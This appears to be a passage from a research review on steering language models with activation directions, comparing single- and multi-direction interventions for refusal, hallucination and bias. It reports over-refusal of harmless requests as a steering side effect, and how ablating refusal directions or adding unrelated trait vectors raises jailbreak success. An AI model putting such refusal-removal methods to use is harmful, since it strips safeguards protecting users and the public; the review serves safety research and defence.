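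A weighted sum can never select B. If w is the weight on refusing harmful requests, A scores 50 + 40w, C scores 90 − 40w and B always scores 65. A scores at least 70 when w is 0.5 or more, and C scores at least 70 when w is 0.5 or less, so one of them always beats B. On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front bends inward. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that no choice of weights can find solutions in these concave parts of the front. If B had scored 75% on both goals, it would have been above the line, and equal weights would have selected it.

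Other ways of combining the goals can select B. Chebyshev scalarisation compares each setting with an ideal outcome, here 90% on both goals, and picks the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 40 points for A and C but 25 for B. We can also maximise one goal while setting a minimum for the others. If the model must answer at least 60% of harmless requests, A is ruled out, and B is selected because it refuses more harmful requests than C.

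These alternatives also have problems. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a simple game with a concave front, in which a player trades the value of treasure against the time it takes to reach it. A weighted sum, tried with 11 weight settings, failed to recover the front. Chebyshev scalarisation found several more solutions but still missed much of the front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored non-linear formulas that could reach concave regions in theory, but one version made the training signal too noisy to control.

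#### How often weighted sums miss good compromises

The most detailed theory is in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), which studies a linear network in which k tasks share a layer of width q. If q is at least k, the network can do its best on every task at once, so the front is a single point and a weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity. Hu and colleagues proved that, for q = 1 and q = k − 1, weighted sums can reach the whole front only if the tasks are related in a restrictive way. For tasks drawn at random in a simple model with q = 1, the probability that they are related in this way falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

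They also trained 100,000 small networks, each with different random weights, to predict forces in three parts of a robot. The results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two of the tasks, leaving a large gap where the balanced solutions should be. Two specialised optimisers found solutions in that gap.

The theorem covers linear networks, not steering, but it suggests that adding goals creates competition for capacity, which adding directions may ease by providing more capacity. An intervention with several directions could then face milder trade-offs than a single-direction one with the same goals.

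Weighted sums have performed better in larger neural networks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) compared them with specialised optimisers on a range of language and vision tasks and found that weighted sums performed as well when the weights were suitable. It attributes some earlier claims that specialised optimisers do better to poorly tuned baselines. Hu and colleagues accept these results and say that no theory yet explains them.

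Randomness is one possible explanation. If a developer sends half of all prompts to setting A and half to setting C, the average score is 70% on each goal, which beats B on both. Hu and colleagues show that allowing such mixtures makes the front convex, so weighted sums can reach all of it. For safety, though, a good average may not be enough, because someone who keeps repeating a harmful request will soon reach setting C, which refuses only half of harmful requests.

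Language models choose their words at random, so a single model can in principle contain a mixture like this. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyses training that rewards two goals and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It shows that, under idealised conditions, weighted sums can reach the entire front with this kind of training. The result assumes that training can produce any pattern of output probabilities. Adjusting a few steering strengths is much less flexible, so concave fronts remain a more serious concern for steering than for full fine-tuning.

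Even when weighted sums can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights may produce very unevenly spaced outcomes. Jiang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source. Their method adjusts the weights according to the gaps between earlier results, and roughly halved the unevenness, from 0.65 to 0.30 on a standard measure. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found a similar problem with other formulas. Several could reach the inside of a concave front, but with some of them, many settings gave outcomes in the same small region.

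These difficulties matter little if the goals hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) optimised the software that surrounds AI agents for two objectives. On a secure-programming benchmark, the Pareto front had only two solutions in the early rounds, and by the last round one solution was best on both objectives.

Safety goals can conflict sharply. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trained language models to be helpful, humorous and harmless. Models trained only for helpfulness, humour or harmlessness scored 0.76, 0.53 and 0.42 respectively on their own goal, but all scored below zero on the other two. Agnihotri's method maximises one goal while keeping the others above a minimum. It scored above zero on all three goals (0.39, 0.22 and 0.17), but these scores were only 40% to 51% of the specialised models' scores. A rival method did worse on helpfulness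 and humour but better on harmlessness, so neither method was best on all three.

A weighted-sum method scored between −0.09 and 0.08 on the three goals, well behind both. Given the earlier trouble with poorly tuned baselines, this is only modest evidence against weighted sums. Minimum levels still require tuning, since three goals need two minimums. Agnihotri sets them automatically, as a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. One advantage of minimums for safety is that developers can state them directly, for example as the highest acceptable attack success rate.

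Training for several goals at once can also cause gradient conflict, where a step that helps one goal would hurt another. Goals that are compatible overall can still conflict at a particular step, so gradient conflict is evidence about how training proceeds more than about the final trade-off.

### Testing combinations

CAM-Steer covers seven harm categories, which form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty combinations. Testing each combination with 100 prompts would require 12,700 replies for every version of an intervention. Ten categories would form 1,023 combinations.

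Researchers usually test a small sample of the possible combinations. Ghasemi and colleagues collected 13 character traits, which form 8,191 combinations. Their main experiments covered all 25 combinations of up to three traits from a subset of five. They also tested 15 of the 78 possible pairs from the full set, chosen at random. They said that testing every larger combination on every model was not computationally feasible.

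A single-direction intervention has to handle the same 127 kinds of prompt, because a prompt can involve both fraud and a privacy violation whichever method the developer uses. But a method that blends directions differently for each prompt needs more careful testing, because it makes a different change for each combination and may work on two categories separately but fail when they appear together. Adding the same vector every time avoids this extra risk, although the model may still respond to that vector differently on different prompts.

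If most problems involve only one or two categories, developers can test the seven categories alone and in pairs, which reduces the number of combinations from 127 to 28 (7 + 21). This would miss any failure that appears only when three or more categories occur together.

### Why more directions can't lower the best training score

When an intervention adds directions to the model's activations, using more directions can't lower the best attainable score on the training prompts, because the extra strengths can be set to zero. This argument requires the larger set of interventions to contain the smaller one, which often isn't true of ablation. Ablating d₁ and d₂ together has no setting that leaves d₂ untouched, so it can do worse than ablating d₁ alone, even with a perfect search. Giving each direction an adjustable strength, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete removal, restores the guarantee.

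Extra goals, by contrast, can lower the best attainable score on the original goal. So the best score a multi-dimensional intervention can reach may be higher or lower than that of a single-direction one, depending on which kind of dimension its designers added.

The guarantee also applies only to training prompts. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) similarly notes that an algorithm that guarantees Pareto-optimal trade-offs during training doesn't guarantee them on new data. In its experiment on reducing bias, that algorithm and a weighted sum produced similar Pareto fronts on unseen data.

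Searching over more settings widens the gap between results on training prompts and results on new ones. Suppose every setting of an intervention has a true success rate of 50%, and we test each on 100 prompts. Chance alone would typically move a result by about 5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of 63 settings would appear to succeed about 62% of the time, and the best of 3,087 about 68%. The effect would be smaller in practice because real settings are tested on the same prompts and often resemble each other. But some of the apparent advantage of a method with more settings may still be luck, which only a test on new prompts can reveal.

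### When several vectors are really one

Many interventions that seem to use several directions add only one vector. If the strengths are fixed and all the vectors are added at the same layer, the model's later layers receive only their sum, which is itself a single steering vector. In the first example above, adding two directions with a cosine of 0.5 at strengths of 2/3 is the same as adding one vector, about 1.15 long, that points midway between them.

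Experiments commonly combine several behaviours into a single steering vector. As a baseline, *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) computes a vector for each behaviour, multiplies each by 3 and adds their sum at layer 10.

The nesting argument then favours the single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while a fixed combination of seven directions has only seven strengths. Every such combination is itself a single vector, so the best single vector must do at least as well on the training prompts. An experiment that compares a fixed sum with a difference-in-means vector therefore compares two single-direction interventions. Starting from seven known directions can still be useful, because it reduces the search from 4,096 numbers to seven.

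Such an intervention has a multi-dimensional effect on activations only if it differs from a fixed sum in at least one of three ways. One way is for the strengths to depend on the input, so that different prompts receive vectors pointing in different directions. CAM-Steer does this, and its vectors can span several dimensions across many prompts.

The vectors can also be added at different layers. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, compared this with merging the vectors into one, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They computed vectors for five behaviours, including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and agreeableness, and tried eight ways of merging them. With the merged vectors, only short-sightedness still responded substantially in the intended direction. When they instead added the five vectors at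 five consecutive layers, short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when steered alone. Two other behaviours responded less reliably, and the fifth, a form of sycophancy, had barely responded even to its own vector.

The separation between layers is only partial. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector added at layer 11 is still largely present at layer 12, along with whatever the model has computed in response to it. van der Weij and colleagues expected such interactions because each later vector is added to activations that earlier steering has already changed. Kang and colleagues also added each vector at the layer where it worked best, but two of their three vectors had the same best layer, so their three-way test added only two separate vectors, one of which was the sum of the two that shared a layer.

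The third way is to use an operation other than addition. Ablating two directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles changes the activation h by −(h·d₁)d₁ − (h·d₂)d₂. If d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), the change is (−3, −1) for h = (3, 1) and (−1, −4) for h = (1, 4). Adding a fixed vector could not produce both changes, and neither could ablating any single direction.

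## In what predictable ways do single-direction interventions fail?

Steering a model with a single refusal direction usually makes it refuse more harmless requests too. A direction computed from one kind of prompt may also have little effect on another kind. Steering toward one safety goal can change the model's behaviour on others, and steering for a trait unrelated to safety can weaken refusal. Researchers can predict some of these failures quite well, and better data may fix one of them without adding more directions.

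### Over-refusal rises with refusal

Adding a refusal direction shifts every activation by the same amount, whether the request is harmful or not. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along this direction exceeds 5. Two harmful requests have components of 8 and 4, and two harmless ones have components of 4.5 and 1, so the model refuses only the first harmful request. Steering by 1.5 raises these to 9.5, 5.5, 6 and 2.5. The model now refuses both harmful requests, but also the first harmless one.

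Steering never changes the order of the two requests, so no steering strength can make this model refuse the harmful request at 4 and answer the harmless one at 4.5. In this simplified picture, steering is equivalent to lowering the threshold for refusal, which helps if the threshold was too high but doesn't make the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested eleven refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts from a different category and 32 harmless ones. Some categories involved hate speech, crime or other unsafe content. Others contained requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something a text model can't do.

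The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a full range of −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since recomputing a category's direction from other prompts gave nearly the same vector, with cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99.

Yet the eleven directions had similar effects on refusal. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, ten of the directions raised the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 85% in all three models. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. No direction greatly increased refusals of harmful prompts without a similar increase in refusals of harmless ones.

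At such high strengths, though, the directions could hardly have differed, because the models refused almost everything. The results at lower strengths are more informative. In Gemma, the ranges across the eleven directions were:

| Strength | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

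The ranges in the last column are wide mostly because some directions take effect at lower strengths than others. Five of the directions have a setting at which Gemma refuses 65% to 69% of harmless requests, and at those settings it refuses 95% to 100% of harmful ones. The directions therefore seem to produce roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but at different strengths.

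Weak steering may also be worthwhile. At strength 10 in the table, Gemma refused about nine in ten harmful requests and fewer than a third of harmless ones. The unsteered model should refuse half of each, so this looks like an improvement on both counts, but that baseline may be unreliable. Unsteered Llama's measured refusal rates in a similar sweep were 44% for harmful requests and 26% for harmless ones. Steering Llama at strength 1 raised correct refusals by 2 to 16 percentage points and false refusals by 4 to 8. Some directions therefore raised correct refusals more than false ones, as one would expect if the model's original threshold for refusing was slightly too high.

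Siu and colleagues left steering toward refusal out of SteeringSafety, reasoning that it makes models refuse indiscriminately and that their unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of harmful prompts. The Gemma results suggest that this steering causes indiscriminate refusal only at high strengths.

The choice of direction has a clearer effect on how a model refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand the question. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that an AI can't steal. In Gemma, the second direction produced this kind of refusal on all 25 test prompts. The pattern was weaker in Llama. Under the same direction, its most common type of refusal cited safety and made up only 48% of replies.

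To explain why such different directions have similar effects, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. The researchers averaged the ten features most specific to refusal in each category and steered with the result. Correct and false refusals again rose together. Many of the features were common to all the categories, so the eleven directions may be different combinations of largely the same features.

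Adding more refusal vectors wouldn't remove this trade-off if their strengths were fixed, because their sum is another fixed vector. The strength would have to depend on the prompt, or the method would need a separate way to reduce false refusals. There is some evidence that false refusals could be reduced separately. In Gemma, a direction that separates the harmless prompts the model refuses from those it answers had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the main refusal direction, so false refusals may have a partly separate source. However, a low cosine doesn't guarantee independent control, since later layers can connect directions that start out at right angles.

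### Directions from narrow data transfer poorly

The same researchers also ablated each direction to test how general it was, counting how many of a model's usual refusals disappeared on new prompts from all eleven categories. Ablation removed between 0% and 73.5% of these refusals, and only 3 of the 33 combinations of direction and model exceeded 40%. A direction from what they describe as mixed data generalised far better, removing 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen.

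The mixed-data intervention is still a single direction. It therefore seems that broader data achieved what one might have expected to need several directions. But the detailed results make breadth a less convincing explanation. The figure for Qwen came from a curated set of prompts from one dataset, and the figures for Llama and Gemma were the best of five draws from a filtered mix. Averages give a fairer comparison:

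| Data used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (median of eleven) | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Unfiltered mix of categories (average of five draws) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered mix of categories (average of five draws) | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Curated set from one dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

Mixing the categories helped, but selecting the prompts carefully helped at least as much. The curated direction and one of the eleven single-category directions both drew their prompts from WildGuardMix, and each used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The ordinary WildGuardMix direction removed 12.5% of refusals in Qwen and 1.8% in Gemma, while the curated one removed 87.1% and 75.8%. A poor result with one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model needs several, because different prompts might have produced a much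 better single direction.

One likely reason for the poor transfer is that difference in means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If all the harmful prompts involve hate speech, the direction will represent hate speech as well as refusal. As with the weaker directions in a refusal cone, a developer who adds this direction can compensate for the impurity by steering harder, but ablation removes only part of the refusal component and has no adjustable strength.

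This would explain why nearly all eleven directions could induce refusal but few could remove it. It may not be the whole explanation, because ablating the ordinary WildGuardMix direction had almost no effect on Gemma, even though that direction was the closest of the eleven to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

Even a well-chosen direction removed some kinds of refusal more effectively than others. In Gemma, the curated direction removed 96% of refusals in the seven categories related to safety and content policy, but only 25% in the four categories of incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92% and 76%) and Llama (65% and 53%). This broadly agrees with Wang, Miehling and colleagues, who found that directions for safety refusals have little control over other refusals. By contrast, transfer between languages, where only the wording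 of the requests changed, was near-perfect.

A direction computed from a single category is therefore likely to transfer poorly, but it is hard to predict which categories are exceptions. The direction from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, was the best of the eleven in Qwen and nearly useless in Gemma. Results also vary by chance, and five draws of the same unfiltered mix in Qwen gave results between 17% and 64%. Developers can guard against this by computing several candidate directions and testing them on categories that weren't used to compute them.

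#### From text to images and sound

Transfer is also a concern when developers extend a language model to handle images or audio. These models usually have an encoder that converts the image or sound into activations, which then pass to the part that handles text. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) found that a single direction computed from text prompts still controlled refusal in the text part of several such models. It worked when harmful text came with an image and when the request was spoken. Directions computed similarly in the encoders and connecting layers had little effect there.

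Han and colleagues compared the text and image-side refusal directions with random ones in one vision model. The text direction affected the model's preference for refusing more than any of 50 random directions did, while the image-side directions ranked near the middle. This is good evidence that the single refusal direction still works when a model accepts new types of input, at least for harmful text. When harmful text was paired with a harmless image, the effect depended on the text. On a benchmark of unsafe visual content, the text direction still had the largest effect, but it was much smaller than before. Han and colleagues limit their conclusion to directions found by difference in means, so another method might find a usable refusal direction in the encoders.

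### Other safety goals shift

SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, gives the broadest picture of how single-direction steering affects other goals. It applies five methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two methods ablate a difference-in-means direction, one adds such a direction, and two add a direction along which activations vary most. The methods target refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. The benchmark tests the robustness of refusal by measuring how easily steering removes it. It also covers reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

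Effectiveness is the share of the available improvement on the target, and entanglement is the root mean square of the changes outside the target area. Suppose steering raises one score outside that area by 10 percentage points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged. The average change is zero, but entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Improvements count as much as losses, so high entanglement means that other scores changed a lot, but not necessarily that the model became less safe.

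Refusal was the easiest target to change. The two ablation methods achieved more than half of the possible change in Llama and Qwen. Bias steering had a consistent but small effect, always below 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well. The effect on hallucination was much less predictable. Two methods for reducing unsupported factual claims had a large effect in Llama, but no method did much in Gemma or Qwen.

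For hallucination, side effects were often large compared with the benefit. Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement, so a ratio of 1 means that closing 10% of the gap to a perfect score comes with typical changes of 10 points elsewhere. Only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1 for hallucination. Four, all in Gemma, had negative ratios, meaning that steering made hallucination worse. For refusal, the ablation methods had ratios between 4.6 and 9.7, except in one Gemma case where no direction met the benchmark's limit on changes to ordinary predictions.

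Siu and colleagues suggest that difference in means suits refusal because refusal has a sharp boundary and plenty of contrasting examples, while hallucination may not lie along a single direction. This is one of several explanations they offer, and their data can't distinguish between them. If it is right, hallucination would be a better candidate than refusal for an intervention with several directions.

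#### Which goals shift most

Social behaviours and normative judgement, which covers morality and political views, changed most, whichever area the intervention targeted. Their average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. The largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26% and consistently made models more sycophantic and more likely to encourage users to become attached to them.

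Small samples may inflate some of these averages. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so one changed verdict moves the score by almost a percentage point, and squaring the changes prevents random gains and losses from cancelling. The AI judge also agreed only moderately with people on these behaviours. But such errors couldn't plausibly produce a drop as large as 76%.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, but the test was narrow. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the models had to answer immediately, within 64 tokens, so the benchmark couldn't detect damage to long chains of reasoning. Its filter on changes to ordinary predictions probably also excluded some of the settings most likely to harm general abilities.

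Without that filter, steering had more effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. A conditional version, which steers only when the prompt's activation resembles a reference direction, balanced effect and entanglement better. On refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. On bias, it worked badly because the test prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so steering switched on too often. Single-direction steering can therefore have fewer side effects when it is applied selectively, provided that the relevant prompts are easy to recognise.

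#### Why side effects occur

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, though they stress that their experiments don't establish it. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so moving an activation along one direction also moves it along others.

If overlap were the main cause, a developer could correct for it by adding a second direction that cancels the unwanted movement, using the equations for overlapping directions given earlier. The developer would need a direction for every goal that needs protection, and a way to identify those goals. Identifying them is difficult because the SteeringSafety results show that side effects depend on the method as well as the model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions with the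 supplied text, while another increased them.

Some patterns carry over between models. Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering at every size. A developer can therefore predict fairly well which broad areas to check, even without knowing how much each score will change.

### Steering for an unrelated trait can weaken refusal

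Side effects on refusal are more predictable. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* used vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of them designed to affect refusal. The researchers steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks.

On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The effects were much larger with jailbreaks, where some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised its rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak brought it to 80%.

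The effect of steering toward a trait was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Steering toward hostility to LGBTQ rights generally lowered the attack success rate, as did steering toward cooperation with other AI systems. Both results seem less intuitive than the idea that steering toward sycophancy makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

A vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor of how fast the attack success rate rose as the vector's strength increased. Vectors that pointed away from refusal tended to raise the rate, while those that pointed toward it tended to lower it. Under one of the jailbreaks, cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B.

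The same overlap was linked to false refusals, in which a model refuses harmless requests. In the Qwen models, steering toward self-awareness made false refusals less likely, while steering with the vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. The hostility vector's apparent safety benefit therefore came with the same drawback as steering directly toward refusal.

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in safety, removing it should make the change disappear. The researchers tested this by projecting the refusal direction out of each steering vector, just as ablation projects a direction out of an activation. The effect on attack success shrank, but most of it remained:

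| Model | Variation in safety effects explained by overlap | Reduction in average effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 20% |

Both columns give figures for the same jailbreak. Averaged over the three ways of presenting the requests, the reduction was between 11% and 25%. Overlap is therefore an excellent warning sign in the larger models, but only a small part of the cause. A vector that points away from the refusal direction probably has other components that also weaken refusal, and removing the overlap leaves them in place.

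The researchers offer two explanations for the remaining effect. Refusal may involve directions besides the one they removed, or later layers may turn the corrected vector back into a movement along r. The first explanation would favour intervening on several directions, but it fits poorly with the result in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* that ablating more than one direction brought no meaningful safety benefit. The second would call for a correction that accounts for later layers, however many directions it uses.

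In the Qwen family, attack success depended more steeply on a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction in larger models. A vector whose cosine with that direction was 0.1 lower raised the attack success rate by about 13 more percentage points per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter model, 18 in the 14-billion one and 19 in the 32-billion one. The researchers think this shows that larger models are more sensitive to the alignment between steering vectors and refusal. But they did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in larger models could account for part of the trend. Extending the trend to the much larger commercial models of late 2026 would be risky.

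### Where prediction breaks down

Overlap with a known direction can predict a side effect, but the distance between examples with and without a behaviour doesn't predict how well a vector will produce that behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from unusual punctuation to deception and impersonation of public figures. They expected vectors to work better when the two sets of examples were further apart, but the correlation was −0.045, practically zero.

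The type of behaviour was a better indicator of how well steering worked. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 91 for personality traits, compared with 88 for instructing the model in the prompt. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie.

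Misaligned behaviours were among the easiest to amplify. Steering increased hallucination by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and also effectively increased sycophancy and power-seeking. Siu and colleagues, by contrast, had difficulty reducing hallucination. The two studies used different tests, but together they suggest that we can't reliably judge how easily an intervention will improve a behaviour from how well the same kind of intervention worsens it. A model can invent a fact if it merely tends to answer confidently, but it also needs the relevant knowledge to answer correctly.

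Shifts in political views are the clearest case of an unpredictable side effect. When Siu and colleagues steered models against contradicting supplied text, Gemma became more likely to agree with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The exact size of the shifts is uncertain, because the full paper reports maximums of 28% to the left and 25% to the right, while the abstract on the conference website reports 19% to the left and 21% to the right.

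A developer could not have foreseen this from the goal of the steering or from the results on one model. Since overlap predicted changes to refusal, researchers could test whether it also predicts these shifts. They could compute a direction for political leaning in each model and measure its cosine with the vector used against hallucination. Opposite signs in Gemma and Llama would suggest that developers can predict the shifts by measuring the right direction. If the signs matched, the difference between the models would more likely arise in later layers, and developers would have to run each steered model to find out which way its views had moved.

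## Does using more directions beat one well-chosen direction?

When a steering vector weakens a model's safety, removing the refusal direction from the vector undoes only part of the damage. One response is to remove several directions, which *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* leaves for future work. Another is to look for a better single direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried both. (A conference listing gives only the second half of the paper's title, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*.)

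CAST is short for Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses the same acronym for an unrelated method that steers only when a condition holds, so "constrained ablation" is a clearer name.

### How constrained ablation works

The method starts with an ordinary steering vector v, such as one for power-seeking, and learns a unit vector r to remove from it. It then stretches the result back to the original length:

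ṽ = v − (r·v)r

v* = ṽ × |v| / |ṽ|

The model adds αv* to its activations instead of αv. The ablation changes only the steering vector, not the activations themselves.

The search for r has one objective and two constraints. The objective is to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Li and Kasneci collected 1,844 such requests and presented them either plainly or in one of three jailbreak templates. For each model they listed the tokens that often appear in its refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then compared the probabilities of these tokens over the first four tokens of the reply:

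L_safety = average of Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)), summed over the refusal tokens s

Here p(s) is the token's probability without steering, and q(s) is its probability with the repaired vector. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that token adds 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55, to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the token subtracts about 0.09. The loss can therefore fall below zero, and minimising it can make the model refuse more than it did without steering.

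The first constraint preserves the intended effect. On prompts that bring out the target behaviour, L_effect measures how much the token probabilities under the repaired vector differ from those under the original. It must stay below a tolerance ε, which was 0.003 for the Qwen models and 0.005 for Llama. The second constraint prevents extra false refusals. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, L_false measures how much more likely the repaired vector makes refusal tokens than they are without steering, and its limit is zero.

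Training combines the three into one number:

total = L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ change during training, in what is known as a primal-dual method:

1. Compute the three losses on a batch of prompts.
2. Move r a small step in the direction that lowers the total, then rescale it to length 1.
3. Raise the weight of any constraint that r violates and lower the weight of any that it satisfies, but never below zero.
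4. Repeat with a new batch.

For the first constraint, step 3 is λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(L_effect − ε)), where η sets how fast the weight changes. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the repaired vectors caused too many false refusals at first, so the weight λ₂ rose, and the problem disappeared over about 150 steps.

This means developers don't have to search over fixed weights, but they still have to do some tuning. Li and Kasneci chose ε by trial and adjusted η and the starting weights for each model. Repairing one vector took about 90 minutes on a single data-centre processor for the smaller models and two hours for the largest. The problem also has local optima, so the method may not find the best r.

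### What one learned direction achieved

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They measured attack success on plain harmful requests and under six kinds of jailbreak. These are the averages over all the behaviours and attack conditions, at a steering strength of α = 1:

| Mean attack success rate | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
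|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The last two rows both remove a single direction, so the large gap between them comes entirely from the choice of direction. The gap is even larger in the worst case. Llama's highest attack success rate for any combination of behaviour and attack was 51.2% with the original vector, 51.4% after removing the standard refusal direction and 8.3% after removing the learned one. Similarly, refusal directions computed from mixed data generalised far better than most directions computed from one category.

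The learned direction had the advantage of being trained on jailbreaks, but it also worked on three automated attacks that the training data didn't include. Under one of these attacks, the original vectors raised Qwen 14B's attack success rate by an average of 36.7 percentage points, while the repaired ones raised it by 2.5.

The repaired vectors mostly kept the intended effect. An AI judge scored how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, and the average change was 105% of the original in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. False refusals of ordinary requests barely changed. On the harmless requests in XSTest, false refusals in Llama rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original steering, but that steering had reduced them, so they ended up close to the unsteered level.

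The constraints were essential to this result. Li and Kasneci repeated the training for Llama's corrigibility vector with one or both constraints removed. All figures are changes from the unsteered model:

| Version | Attack success (points) | Corrigibility (0–10 scale) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering vector | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
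| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Without constraints, attack success fell by a further 2.3 points, but false refusals were 50 points above the unsteered level. The model refused so many questions that its corrigibility score also fell. Every repaired version removed a single direction, so the differences come from the goals the search had to meet.

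### The comparison of ranks

Li and Kasneci also let the method remove a subspace of two, four or eight directions from Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector. They later repeated this with a vector that makes replies shorter. The figures are again changes from the unsteered model, with attack success averaged over the seven attack conditions:

| Directions removed | Power-seeking: attack success | Power-seeking: effect | Power-seeking: false refusals | Brevity: attack success | Brevity: effect |
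|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 | +8.0 | −10.69 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 | −12.3 | −10.91 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 | −11.6 | −10.85 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 | −11.4 | −10.32 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 | −10.3 | −10.66 |

For the power-seeking vector, removing two directions reduced attack success by 1.9 points more than removing one, but lost over half of the intended effect. This loss didn't occur with four or eight directions, or with the brevity vector, for which a more negative effect means shorter replies.

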